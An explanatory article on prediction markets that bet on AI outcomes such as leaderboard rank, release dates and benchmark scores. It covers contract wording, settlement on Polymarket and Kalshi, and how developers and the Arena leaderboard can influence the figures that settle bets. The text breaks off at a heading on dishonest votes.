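# Prediction markets on AI outcomes: resolution sources, settlement review and who may trade

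## What is a prediction market on an AI outcome?

A prediction market lets people buy and sell claims on future events. Each claim, known as an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders bet on elections, sports, inflation figures and the weather. They also bet on AI outcomes, such as which company's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month, whether a developer will release a model before a given date, or how high a system will score on a test. Somebody has to decide whether the event happened. With AI, the people who know most about the outcome often work for the companies concerned.

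### An event contract and its price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the top model on a certain leaderboard at the end of the month. A trader buys 100 Yes contracts at 30 cents each, for $30. If Anthropic is on top, the trader receives $100, a profit of $70. If another company is on top, the trader loses the $30. Another trader takes the other side by buying 100 No contracts at 70 cents each, and stands to gain $30 or lose $70. Either trader can sell before the month ends. If the price of Yes rises to 45 cents, for example, the first trader can sell for a profit of $15. All these figures are before fees.

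The two stakes add up to $100, which the venue (the exchange or platform that lists the contract) will owe the winning side. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), treats it as a basic condition of the design that the money in the pot must always cover the most the venue could owe under any outcome. A bookmaker, by contrast, only promises to pay, and gives each customer separate odds. In a prediction market, all Yes contracts are identical, so holders can trade them freely and the price reflects the odds.

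The same survey formally defines an event contract as a set of possible outcomes, a set of claims, a rule for what each claim pays under each outcome, and a time of resolution. A separate function returns the outcome, and its answer never changes after the time of resolution. This definition does not allow for a mistaken answer, but in practice the answer comes from a person or a voting system, and either can be wrong.

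People read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance because that is the probability at which a buyer expects to break even. A buyer who thinks the event has probability *p* expects to make *p* × $1 − $0.30 on each contract, which is positive only if *p* is above 30%. Traders therefore have a reason to buy if they think the event is more likely than that and to sell if they think it is less likely, and the price moves until the two sides balance.

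A contract's price gives only an approximate probability, because fees and the cost of tying up money for months distort it, and because buyers offer less than sellers ask. One snapshot of Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the company would go public at between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. At the time, a Yes contract cost 68.3 cents and a No contract cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3.

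In busy markets, prices can approximate probabilities well. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 markets on professional basketball games and found that prices differed from the frequency of wins by less than three percentage points on average. The monthly AI leaderboard contest produced only fifteen winners between August 2025 and October 2026, too few for a test of that size.

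### Where people trade

Kalshi is a US exchange where customers trade in dollars. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees US futures and other derivatives, licensed Kalshi in 2020, and the exchange opened to the public in 2021. The CFTC approved a new rule on prediction markets on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the rule as a review procedure for contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, a list that does not include AI.

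Polymarket runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and its contracts are digital tokens. After a settlement with the CFTC, it shut out US customers from 2022 until December 2025. It now has a separate US venue, Polymarket US, and directs American visitors there from its main site. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) cites a measurement of about $14.77 billion in trades on the US venue in October 2026. The AI volumes below for Polymarket come from contracts on its main site.

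Metaculus and Manifold don't use cash stakes. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. Manifold's users trade with play money, and the person who wrote a question usually decides its answer. When a question on either site is decided wrongly, people lose points and reputation rather than money, so these sites can allow vaguer questions than a venue that pays out dollars.

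### From listing to payout

Each month Polymarket lists contracts on which company has the "best AI model", with one contract per company. Several parties handle each contract, such as the one on Google for December 2026.

Polymarket influences a market's result first by writing the rules. It tells traders in its documentation that the rules, not the title, decide the outcome. In the December market, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), "best" means first on the text leaderboard of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, so a model can be the best at coding or scientific work and still lose. Polymarket can also influence the result after trading begins by publishing clarifications, as long as they don't change the basic intent of the question.

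The leaderboard is the resolution source, meaning the publication that decides the outcome. Arena shows users answers from different models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into scores. Arena's staff can affect the result by choosing which models to list and how to count the votes. Voters and developers can also affect it, the developers by choosing what to release and when. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Six days later, DeFi Rate found it in third place with a score of 1,523, sixteen points behind the leader, another Google model.

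The check time, when the source is used to settle the contract, is noon Eastern Time on 31 December. If Arena is offline then, settlement is delayed until the site returns. Kalshi checks the same leaderboard at 10 a.m. for its own December contracts, so if the leader changes between 10 a.m. and noon, the two venues could give different answers to what looks like the same question.

After the check time, someone has to propose an outcome. Polymarket uses an optimistic oracle from UMA, a separate blockchain project. This system accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time. According to Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and a proposer who is wrong or too early loses it. In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited software that connects Polymarket's new contracts to a managed version of the oracle. In that version, however,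 administrators can restrict who may propose and change the size of the bond, and only an approved party can finalise a result.

Anyone who challenges a proposed outcome must do so within two hours and post a bond equal to the proposer's. The first challenge starts a new round with a new proposal. A second challenge sends the dispute to a vote of people who hold UMA's token, after one or two days of debate. The whole dispute takes four to six days. If no one challenges a proposal, it stands, so settlement usually depends on who proposes first and whether anyone watching is willing and able to post $750 to challenge it.

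Proposals are rarely disputed. Jia and colleagues counted 4,334 disputes against 2,123,464 proposals in Polymarket's records up to 1 September 2026, or about one in 490. That figure covers every subject on the site. The low rate is only weak evidence that the proposals were accurate, because disputes would also be rare if few people checked the small markets.

Once the outcome is final, trading stops, holders of winning tokens exchange them for $1 each, and the losing tokens are worthless. This exchange is called settlement, and it follows resolution, which is the decision on the outcome. The code that OpenZeppelin reviewed sets no limit on how long a contract can stay unresolved if the approved party fails to act.

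Kalshi's settlement process is shorter. Under its *TOPMODEL* terms, a trader bets on one model rather than a company. The "source agency" is LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena. If two models tie for first, a series of tie-breaks picks one. Kalshi normally pays out by the following day, and later revisions to the leaderboard don't affect the payout. The terms don't provide for a public proposal or a bonded challenge. Kalshi may review the outcome before it pays, at its "sole discretion", and if the source doesn't provide a result on the day, Kalshi has the right to determine the payouts. Kalshi therefore writes the rule, applies it and decides whether to review the outcome. This makes settlement quick and inexpensive, and traders know who is responsible for the decision.

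### The kinds of AI contract and how much people bet on them

Contracts on leaderboard rank are the most visible kind. Some are monthly, and others are on whether a company will hold first place at any time before a deadline. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms, a company wins if it has the top model at any daily 10 a.m. check in the period, but a tie for first does not count. The brokerage Robinhood has also offered its customers a contract of this type, *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, and promised to pay $1 per correct contract, usually within an hour of resolution.

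Release-date contracts are bets on whether a developer will release a given model by a deadline. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms count a release to only some paying customers, but not a closed test version.

Some contracts depend on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* terms use the average coding score on LiveBench, a public benchmark site. Other contracts depend on whether a score reaches a threshold. One example is a Polymarket contract for 2026, which Struct records as *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*

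The remaining contracts concern capabilities, such as whether an AI system can do a stated task by a stated year, and corporate events, such as Anthropic's stock market listing. Deciding whether a system "can do" something usually takes judgement, while a stock price is unambiguous.

The monthly leaderboard contests have the best trading records. DeFi Rate compiled the following figures from the two venues' data feeds.

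| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume ($ million) | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume ($ million) |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Aug 2025 | Google | 7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 |
| Sep 2025 | Google | 2.92 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 |
| Oct 2025 | Google | 4.66 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 |
| Nov 2025 | Google | 7.48 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 |
| Dec 2025 | Google | 36.33 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 |
| Jan 2026 | Google | 28.97 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54 |
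| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | 22.46 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.23 |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | 16.22 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.56 |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | 21.09 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 1.41 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.88 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.90 |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | 22.32 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 0.06 |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | 8.23 | No listed model | 1.69 |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | 3.27 | Claude Opus 5 Max | 0.16 |
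| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | 4.24 | No listed model | 0.25 |
| Oct 2026 | Google | 4.24 | No listed model | 0.10 |

Over the fifteen months, the totals are about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. The two columns are not strictly comparable because DeFi Rate counted each Kalshi contract at its face value of $1, even if the buyer paid five cents, but used Polymarket's own reported totals. Two of the Polymarket totals match copies of its listings on another site, Accrue, which shows $29.0 million for January 2026 and $7.5 million for November 2025.

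Those copies also show that a substantial part of the total volume was trading on companies that lost. In January, the contract on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, accounted for $7.5 million of the $29.0 million and ended up worthless. In November, the French developer Mistral accounted for $2.7 million of the $7.5 million, and it lost too. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how much money was bet on the companies with a real chance of winning.

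Other AI contracts are smaller still. At the time of the snapshot, the contract on Anthropic's valuation had drawn $319,365, and the one on Arena scores had drawn $89,000 from 378 traders.

All of this trading is tiny by industry standards. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on that year's US elections at $2.7 billion, more than twelve times the fifteen-month total for the leaderboard contests. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports $19.46 billion in trading across all prediction markets in a single week of September, 80.5% of it on Kalshi. The leaderboard contests drew about $4.5 million that whole month.

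### Why these markets are hard to govern

Few people know an AI outcome early, but those few may know it with near certainty, whereas nobody can know the result of a national election weeks ahead. A developer may have a release date in its internal calendar, for example. Before 18 November, some people at Google knew that Neon was coming and how well it did in their own tests. When such people trade, whoever takes the other side loses to them, which economists call adverse selection. In a market with 378 participants, one well-informed trader can do a lot of damage. Some AI developers' staff are already suspected of trading this way.

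Some of the same people can also change the outcome. A manager could reverse the result of a release-date contract, without lying, by moving a launch from Friday to Monday. A large developer is unlikely to reschedule a product to win a bet, because the sums are too small. It is more plausible that an individual employee would, because a few tens of thousands of dollars is significant to one person and a small delay is easy to explain.

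The organizations that measure AI outcomes often depend on the companies they measure. A leaderboard is of little use without the newest models, and developers grant access to them. For release-date contracts, Kalshi names the developer itself as the source agency, so the company whose conduct is the subject of the bet also supplies the statement that settles it.

Venues restrict who may trade. The crypto wallet Solflare offers a contract on top-ranked models in 2026, *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, that bars employees of the source agency and anyone who holds material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that would move the price. On a leaderboard contract, the source agency is the organization that runs the leaderboard, so the first ban doesn't cover staff at OpenAI or Google. They are barred only if they hold material non-public information, and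 the venue would have to find that out.

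## What must a contract say about its resolution source?

To settle a contract on the top AI model, someone opens a web page, finds a number and compares it with the rule. The rule has to specify each step, because a leaderboard has many tables, changes almost daily and sometimes goes offline. The wording varies a lot, even between contracts on the same venue. The table compares Kalshi's *TOPAI* and *CODINGMODEL* terms with Polymarket's rule for its year-end contest, as copied in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* All times are Eastern.

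| Element | Kalshi *TOPAI* | Kalshi *CODINGMODEL* | Polymarket, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Chatbot Arena leaderboard | LiveBench | Chatbot Arena leaderboard |
| Figure | Overall Arena Elo ranking (UB) | Coding Average | "Rank" on the text leaderboard |
| Filter | No mention | No mention | Style control off |
| Check time | 10 a.m. every day in the period | 10 a.m. on one date | Noon on 31 December 2026 |
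| Later revisions | Do not count | Do not count | No mention |
| Change of method | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Source unavailable | No clause | Kalshi determines payouts | Wait for its return; if it never returns, use another source |

### The page, the column and the filter

"First on Arena" could mean many things, because Arena ranks models on separate boards for text, documents, web search, images and video, and readers can narrow a board to expert prompts or to one occupation. If a contract's rule doesn't name the board and the category, each side can cite a different ranking to support its claim.

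Even the leaderboard's name and web address are unstable. Kalshi's *TOPAI* instructions link to a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while its *AISPIKE* terms, for contracts on Arena scores, link to an old LMSYS site. The leaderboard has since moved and is now called "Arena". Kalshi treats these links as a convenience and not as part of the binding terms, so a dead link doesn't void a contract. But the contract then identifies its source only by the names of an organization and a leaderboard that has since been renamed.

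The same leaderboard can also exist in two versions. On Hugging Face, the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the top ten on Arena's website but missing from the dataset Arena publishes. A staff member then updated the dataset by hand. A rule can specify which version counts with a short phrase such as "the website, not the dataset".

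Polymarket has used different columns to resolve similar bets. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* used "Score", and Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* used "Rank". Polymarket's *Second-best AI Lab end of October?* used "Lab Rank", which ranks companies rather than models.

Whether the column matters depends on how the source calculates rank. Under the "Rank (UB)" formula in Kalshi's terms, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. Model A is statistically better than model B only if the bottom of A's confidence interval is above the top of B's. Take three invented models:

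| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Rank (UB) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 1,540 | 1,537 to 1,543 | 1 |
| B | 1,530 | 1,527 to 1,533 | 2 |
| C | 1,525 | 1,510 to 1,540 | 1 |

C has the lowest score, but its interval is so wide that neither A nor B is statistically better. A rule that orders models by rank and then by score therefore puts C second, while one that orders them by score alone puts B second. Both rules put A first, and they always agree on first place because no model can be statistically better than the one with the top score. For second place, using the rank column favours new models, which have fewer votes and so wider intervals.

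Filters can also change which model ranks first. Style control adjusts Arena's scores for an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists, so that formatting counts for less. When LMSYS (2024) introduced it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with a version of GPT-4o for first place in the hard-prompt ranking, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Polymarket's April contest above had style control off, while the one in Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* had it on. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms mention neither style control nor a category, so a trader who read only those terms would not know which ranking to check. The instruction "Remove Style Controls" appears in Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, a summary of a weekly contract with the same tie-breaks.

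### The check time and later revisions

A contract must state the hour as well as the date, because Arena has added models on days when contests end. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol joined the text board on 31 July 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but it doesn't give the hours. Anthropic won the September contest on Polymarket and Google won October's. To verify the September result today, a trader would need a copy of the table from noon on 30 September. Neither *TOPAI* nor Polymarket's year-end rule requires anyone to save one.

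Contradictory dates in a contract are worse than vague ones. Robinhood's weekly contract had an "event day" of 3 August 2026, but under its rule the winner was the top model on 10 August. Claude was trading at 98 cents, so the discrepancy probably mattered little, but in a close week a different model could have won on each date.

How often the source is checked also matters. Under *TOPAI*, which has one check a day at 10 a.m., a lead that begins at 11 a.m. and ends before the next check does not count. Polymarket's rule in Polymarket Explorer's *Will Z.ai have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* sets a deadline of 11:59 p.m. on the last day but no daily check. Read literally, it would pay out on a ten-minute lead, or on a mistake that Arena fixed within the hour.

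Because Kalshi ignores later revisions, traders get a final result quickly and the loser has no reason to lobby the source for a correction. But an error on the page at 10 a.m. becomes the official outcome. A rule could accept a change if the source announces within 24 hours that it corrects an error, and ignore changes that come from new votes, though someone would then have to decide which kind a given change was.

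Sometimes the source hasn't published the figure by the time it is due to be checked. Polymarket handled this well in a market on the first Arena score of xAI's next model. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Next xAI model arena debut*, the check is at noon following the release. If Arena has no score by then, the first one it publishes counts, and if none appears by the end of the seventh day, the market resolves to No.

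### Two companies tied for first

Suppose Google and xAI tie for first place, with scores equal to the last decimal. A trader holds one Yes contract on each.

| Contract | Yes on Google pays | Yes on xAI pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kalshi *TOPAI* | $0 | $0 |
| Kalshi *CODINGMODEL* | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Polymarket, best company at end of 2026 | $1 | $0 |
| Polymarket, first place by the end of 2026 | $1 | $1 |

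Under *TOPAI*, a tie fails the test for that day, although either company can still win on a later one. Under *CODINGMODEL*, the tied companies share the dollar, rounded down to a whole cent, so a three-way tie pays 33 cents to each Yes and 67 cents to each No. Polymarket's year-end rule breaks ties alphabetically, which puts Google ahead of xAI, and its contest for first place by a deadline counts a tie as first place. If Google and xAI tied, someone who had paid 40 cents for the Google contract would lose 40 cents under *TOPAI* unless Google won on a later day, gain 10 under *CODINGMODEL*, and gain 60 under either Polymarket rule.

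The tie rule also changes what the price means. Before fees, a *CODINGMODEL* price is the chance that the company wins outright plus half the chance of a two-way tie (and a third of the chance of a three-way tie). With an alphabetical tie-break, it is the chance of winning outright plus the chance of tying with companies further down the alphabet. This alone makes Anthropic's contract worth slightly more than xAI's. The order depends on the names in Polymarket's list, and by October 2026 that list used "SpaceXAI" instead of the "xAI" used in earlier rules, which moved the company ahead of Tencent.

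How often a tie-break matters depends on the figure the contract uses. Unrounded scores almost never tie exactly, so the alphabetical tie-break in Polymarket's current rules is close to irrelevant. It was a bigger risk a year earlier, when the rule in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* applied it immediately after a tied score. Ties under Rank (UB) are common. In the invented example above, A and C tie for first although their scores are 15 points apart, and *TOPAI* would pay nobody that day. This would be true even if both models belonged to Google, because the terms exclude a model "tied with another LLM" without saying that the other must come from a rival, which looks like a drafting mistake. Traders who read an arbitrary tie-break can price it in advance, but few would think to account for a tie between two models from the same company.

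### When the source changes its method

Arena often changes how it calculates scores. In July 2025 it began to give more weight to models that appear less often, and warned that wider confidence intervals would produce more ties. Anyone holding Yes in a contract like *TOPAI* then had a worse chance of being paid, though no model had become better or worse. In May 2026 Arena started to count votes from a new kind of comparison inserted into ordinary chats, and over the following month it added such votes dating back to March. The end-of-May contest fell within that month.

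Contracts on a score are more exposed to recalculation than contracts on a rank. If Arena's recalculation raised every score by 12 points, the order would stay the same. But the leading model stood at 1,539 on 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate, and Accrue lists a Polymarket contract on whether any model will reach 1,550 by the end of the year. The same 12 points would lift that model to 1,551 and change the outcome from No to Yes. Vote counts, which Kalshi uses to break some ties, are no safer, since in August 2025 Arena changed what it includes in them.

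A contract could specify the scoring method in use on the day it is listed, but this works only if the source keeps publishing figures calculated that way. Otherwise, the practical choice is to pay on whatever figure the page shows or to refund everyone after a major change in method. Paying on the displayed figure seems fine for a monthly contract on rankings. It is risky for a contract on a score threshold a year away, and the rules should at least disclose to traders that the method may change.

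Model names can also change. Under *TOPMODEL*, if Arena renames a model, the contract still refers to the same model. A contract tied to the name would have switched to a different model in March 2026, when Arena gave an older version of xAI's image model a dated name and assigned the original name to the newest version.

### When the source is unavailable

If the leaderboard is briefly unavailable, Polymarket waits and uses the first check after it returns. Kalshi amended its rulebook in 2024 so that it may similarly delay expiration until data becomes available. During a delay, traders' money stays locked up and the models' rankings may change.

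Polymarket's rules for a permanent closure of Arena differ between contracts. Its year-end contest and its December contest both use the text leaderboard at noon on 31 December. If Arena closed permanently, the year-end contest would resolve by "another resolution source", which the rule doesn't name. The December contest would resolve to "Other", according to DeFi Rate, and every company would lose. The contract on a score of 1,550 would resolve to No. None of the three rules states how long an outage must last before it counts as permanent.

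Kalshi reserves wider powers. In a 2022 filing with the CFTC, it cited a rule that lets it name a new source agency after trading has begun if something materially affects the reliability or transparency of the old one. The replacement must be "objective and verifiable", and Kalshi must announce it. This power is sensible for an emergency, but traders can't tell beforehand which source they would get. They also can't read Kalshi's reasons for choosing the first one. The filing for Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), a contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best models, includes a confidential appendix on the source agency.

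### How two venues can read one leaderboard and disagree

In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, while all three models that Kalshi listed settled No. DeFi Rate verified both results on 24 November. Neither venue made a mistake, because Polymarket's contract covered any eligible Google model, while Kalshi's covered three named models, none of which finished first.

The same thing happened in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket. Arena had added two versions of Claude Opus 5 on 27 July, four days before the July contest ended, and one of them won Kalshi's August contest. In July, everyone who held a Yes contract to the end lost, probably because Opus 5 was already on top and Kalshi had no contract on it.

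Polymarket's contests between named models include an "Other" option. The rule for 20 June 2026 allows no additions after the market opens, and any unlisted model counts as "Other", so traders can still bet that an unlisted model will win.

Because of these differences, an apparent arbitrage between the two venues can lose money. Suppose a trader buys Yes on Gemini 4 Carbon at Kalshi and No on Google at Polymarket, expecting one of them to pay. If Gemini 4 Argon finishes first, both bets lose.

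The venues check two hours apart, and their rules also differ, so they could resolve differently even with identical coverage. Polymarket's October and December rules exclude models that Arena marks "AutoEval", while *TOPMODEL* has no such exclusion. They also break ties differently. If two models both show a score of 1,539, Polymarket compares the unrounded values. Kalshi's terms refer only to the "Arena Score". If Kalshi reads the displayed figure, the tie goes to the model with more votes, usually the older one. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open took a third approach in *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), checking at about 5 p.m. and breaking ties by score and then by votes.

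Anyone who uses these prices as forecasts has to compare the contracts' rules first, because a gap between two venues' prices may come from different rules rather than a wrong forecast about AI.

### A test with two correct scores

A benchmark's setup can matter more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into interactive puzzles without stating the rules or the goal. The system runs inside a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and how its context is handled.

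In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

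GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with an adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). If a contract paid $1 for GPT-6.2 Astra scoring at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, Yes holders would cite the 100% and No holders the 70.3%. Naming ARC Prize as the source would not settle the dispute, because both figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

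OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup is fairer. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that the harness had lowered the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by discarding its reasoning and cutting off old context. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both preserved. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the official score had been 7.8%. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons between models fair. OpenAI's setup seems better for estimating what customers can get from the product, while ARC Prize's seems better for comparing companies.

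A contract must specify which side of that dispute it follows before trading starts, but it doesn't have to settle which side is right. A workable rule might be: "Yes if ARC Prize publishes, before midnight Eastern Time on 31 December, a score of at least 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 set with the Standard harness. Results with any other harness do not count." The title should also name the harness, since many people will read only the title.

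### How much to fix in advance

A single source is easy to watch and leaves little to argue about unless it fails. A ranked list of sources lets the contract resolve even then, but the contract must state precisely when the next source applies. If the second source applies when the first is "unreliable", a losing trader has an incentive to call the first unreliable. Polymarket's October contract on second place uses the order of each company's best model if the lab ranking is "ambiguous or unavailable". It is easy to check whether a ranking is unavailable but not whether it is ambiguous, so a rule would be safer without "ambiguous". The best version is probably one main source and one named backup, which applies only after the main source has been offline for a fixed number of days.

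Two strangers can apply mechanical rules and get the same answer, but the rules can also produce results nobody intended, such as Google losing because two of its own models tied. A venue with discretion can correct such results, but traders are then betting partly on how the venue will use it, and the venue may have its own interests. Because a leaderboard contract depends on published numbers, its drafters can foresee most odd cases and have little excuse for leaving them to discretion. Questions without a numerical source still require some judgement.

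The remaining choice is whether the rule may change after trading begins. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* kept its rule fixed. Every contract resolved to No in a tie, and according to a note to traders, an amendment effective in April 2025 did not apply. Holders kept the terms they had bought under, including this tie rule, which was harsher than the one in the later weekly contracts. A clarification during trading can fix a rule that no longer matches the source page, but it moves money between people who have already placed their bets.

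Freezing the terms does little harm in a monthly contest, because the venue can fix a bad clause in the next month's edition. Polymarket has improved its contracts this way, and the newer ones use unrounded scores, name a backup ranking and exclude AutoEval models. A contract that runs for a year or more can't rely on a later edition, and its source will probably change a column name or method before it resolves. Its text therefore needs a fallback and a procedure for handling such changes from the first day of trading.

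## Can interested parties move the leaderboards and benchmarks?

Even a well-drafted contract pays out on whatever number the source shows at the check time, and the people who can influence that number may have bet on it. Most of the evidence concerns Arena.

### How Arena turns votes into a score

Arena's visitors vote between two unnamed models and learn the names only afterwards. Arena feeds all the votes into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking competitors from paired contests. The formula gives each AI model a strength, ξ, chosen to fit the votes as closely as possible. The probability that a voter prefers A to B is

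P(A beats B) = e^ξ(A) / (e^ξ(A) + e^ξ(B)).

The formula can compare two models that have never met, as long as they have opponents in common. A vote counts the same whether it is a day or a year old, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). Arena converts the models' strengths to the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 16-point lead, the gap between the top model and Google's Neon in November 2026, means voters prefer the leader only about 52% of the time. A small shift in votes can therefore change the order at the top of the board.

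Arena now ranks models by score alone, so its rank column has no ties. Beside each rank, it shows the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The "Rank (UB)" in Kalshi's terms now appears only as the better end of that range.

Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard includes only models that the public can use, with one exception. A developer can have a model's score listed up to two weeks before release if it publicly commits to the release and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score, and a developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

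The rules for unreleased models are looser. A developer may test several variants under anonymous labels, withdraw any of them and receive the scores privately. If it later releases one, Arena marks the score as preliminary until "enough" people have voted on the released model, but does not specify how many. Arena's changelog has covered changes to its methods since July 2025.

A developer that tests a model privately can learn its score before anyone else, and Polymarket has listed contracts on that score. Struct shows four contracts on the debut score of the next Claude Mythos model, with about $500,000 in combined trading. The model debuted at a score of at least 1,530 but below 1,540. If Anthropic had tested it privately, anyone there who had seen the result could have bet on all four contracts with little risk.

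### The ranked companies are also customers

Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year (The Next Web, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, 2026). The customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*).

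Arena therefore earns its money from companies whose ranks it publishes. They pay by usage rather than by subscription, so an unhappy customer could cut its spending quickly. This doesn't show that Arena has favoured anyone, and it would have a lot to lose, because its evaluations would be worth less if people stopped trusting the ranking. But a small favour, such as adding a model on the 30th of the month instead of the 1st, could decide a contest, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. Venues also have little choice of source. Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by crowd votes, shut down in March 2026.

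### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. The team analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main board before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Several team members disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

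A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best can gain from luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each private score has a standard error of ten points. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. This gain fades as new votes come in. If the variants differ in quality, the developer also gets a lasting gain from learning which one Arena's voters like best.

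To measure the effect, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around ±20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies mainly shows how noisy the scores were. The team's simulation is harder to use because they put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

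Arena, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the paper's simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as more votes arrived. It also argued that every developer could test privately, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the gain, but even 11 points would have lifted the leader of late November 2026 to 1,550 and decided Polymarket's contract on that score.

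Another part of the dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the open models' share at 40.9% and objected that the paper put it at 8.8%. The paper's figure, 8.9% in the published text, covers only fully open-source models. The paper lists another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

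Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena that it had customized to please human voters and that differed from the version people could download. In a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 of the voters' comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd. The customized version had entered in second place. A contract that settled between the two listings would have paid out on a ranking that included a model the public could not use.

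Arena has since tightened some rules. It publishes a list of retired models, and the written promise that a model won't change before release is aimed at cases like Meta's. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it would label a model's score provisional until it received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. The label now applies to every privately tested model, but the rule no longer specifies 2,000 votes. Arena did not adopt the team's proposals to publish every private score and set a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Traders therefore can't tell whether a new score is the best of two attempts or of fifty.

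### Dishonest votes

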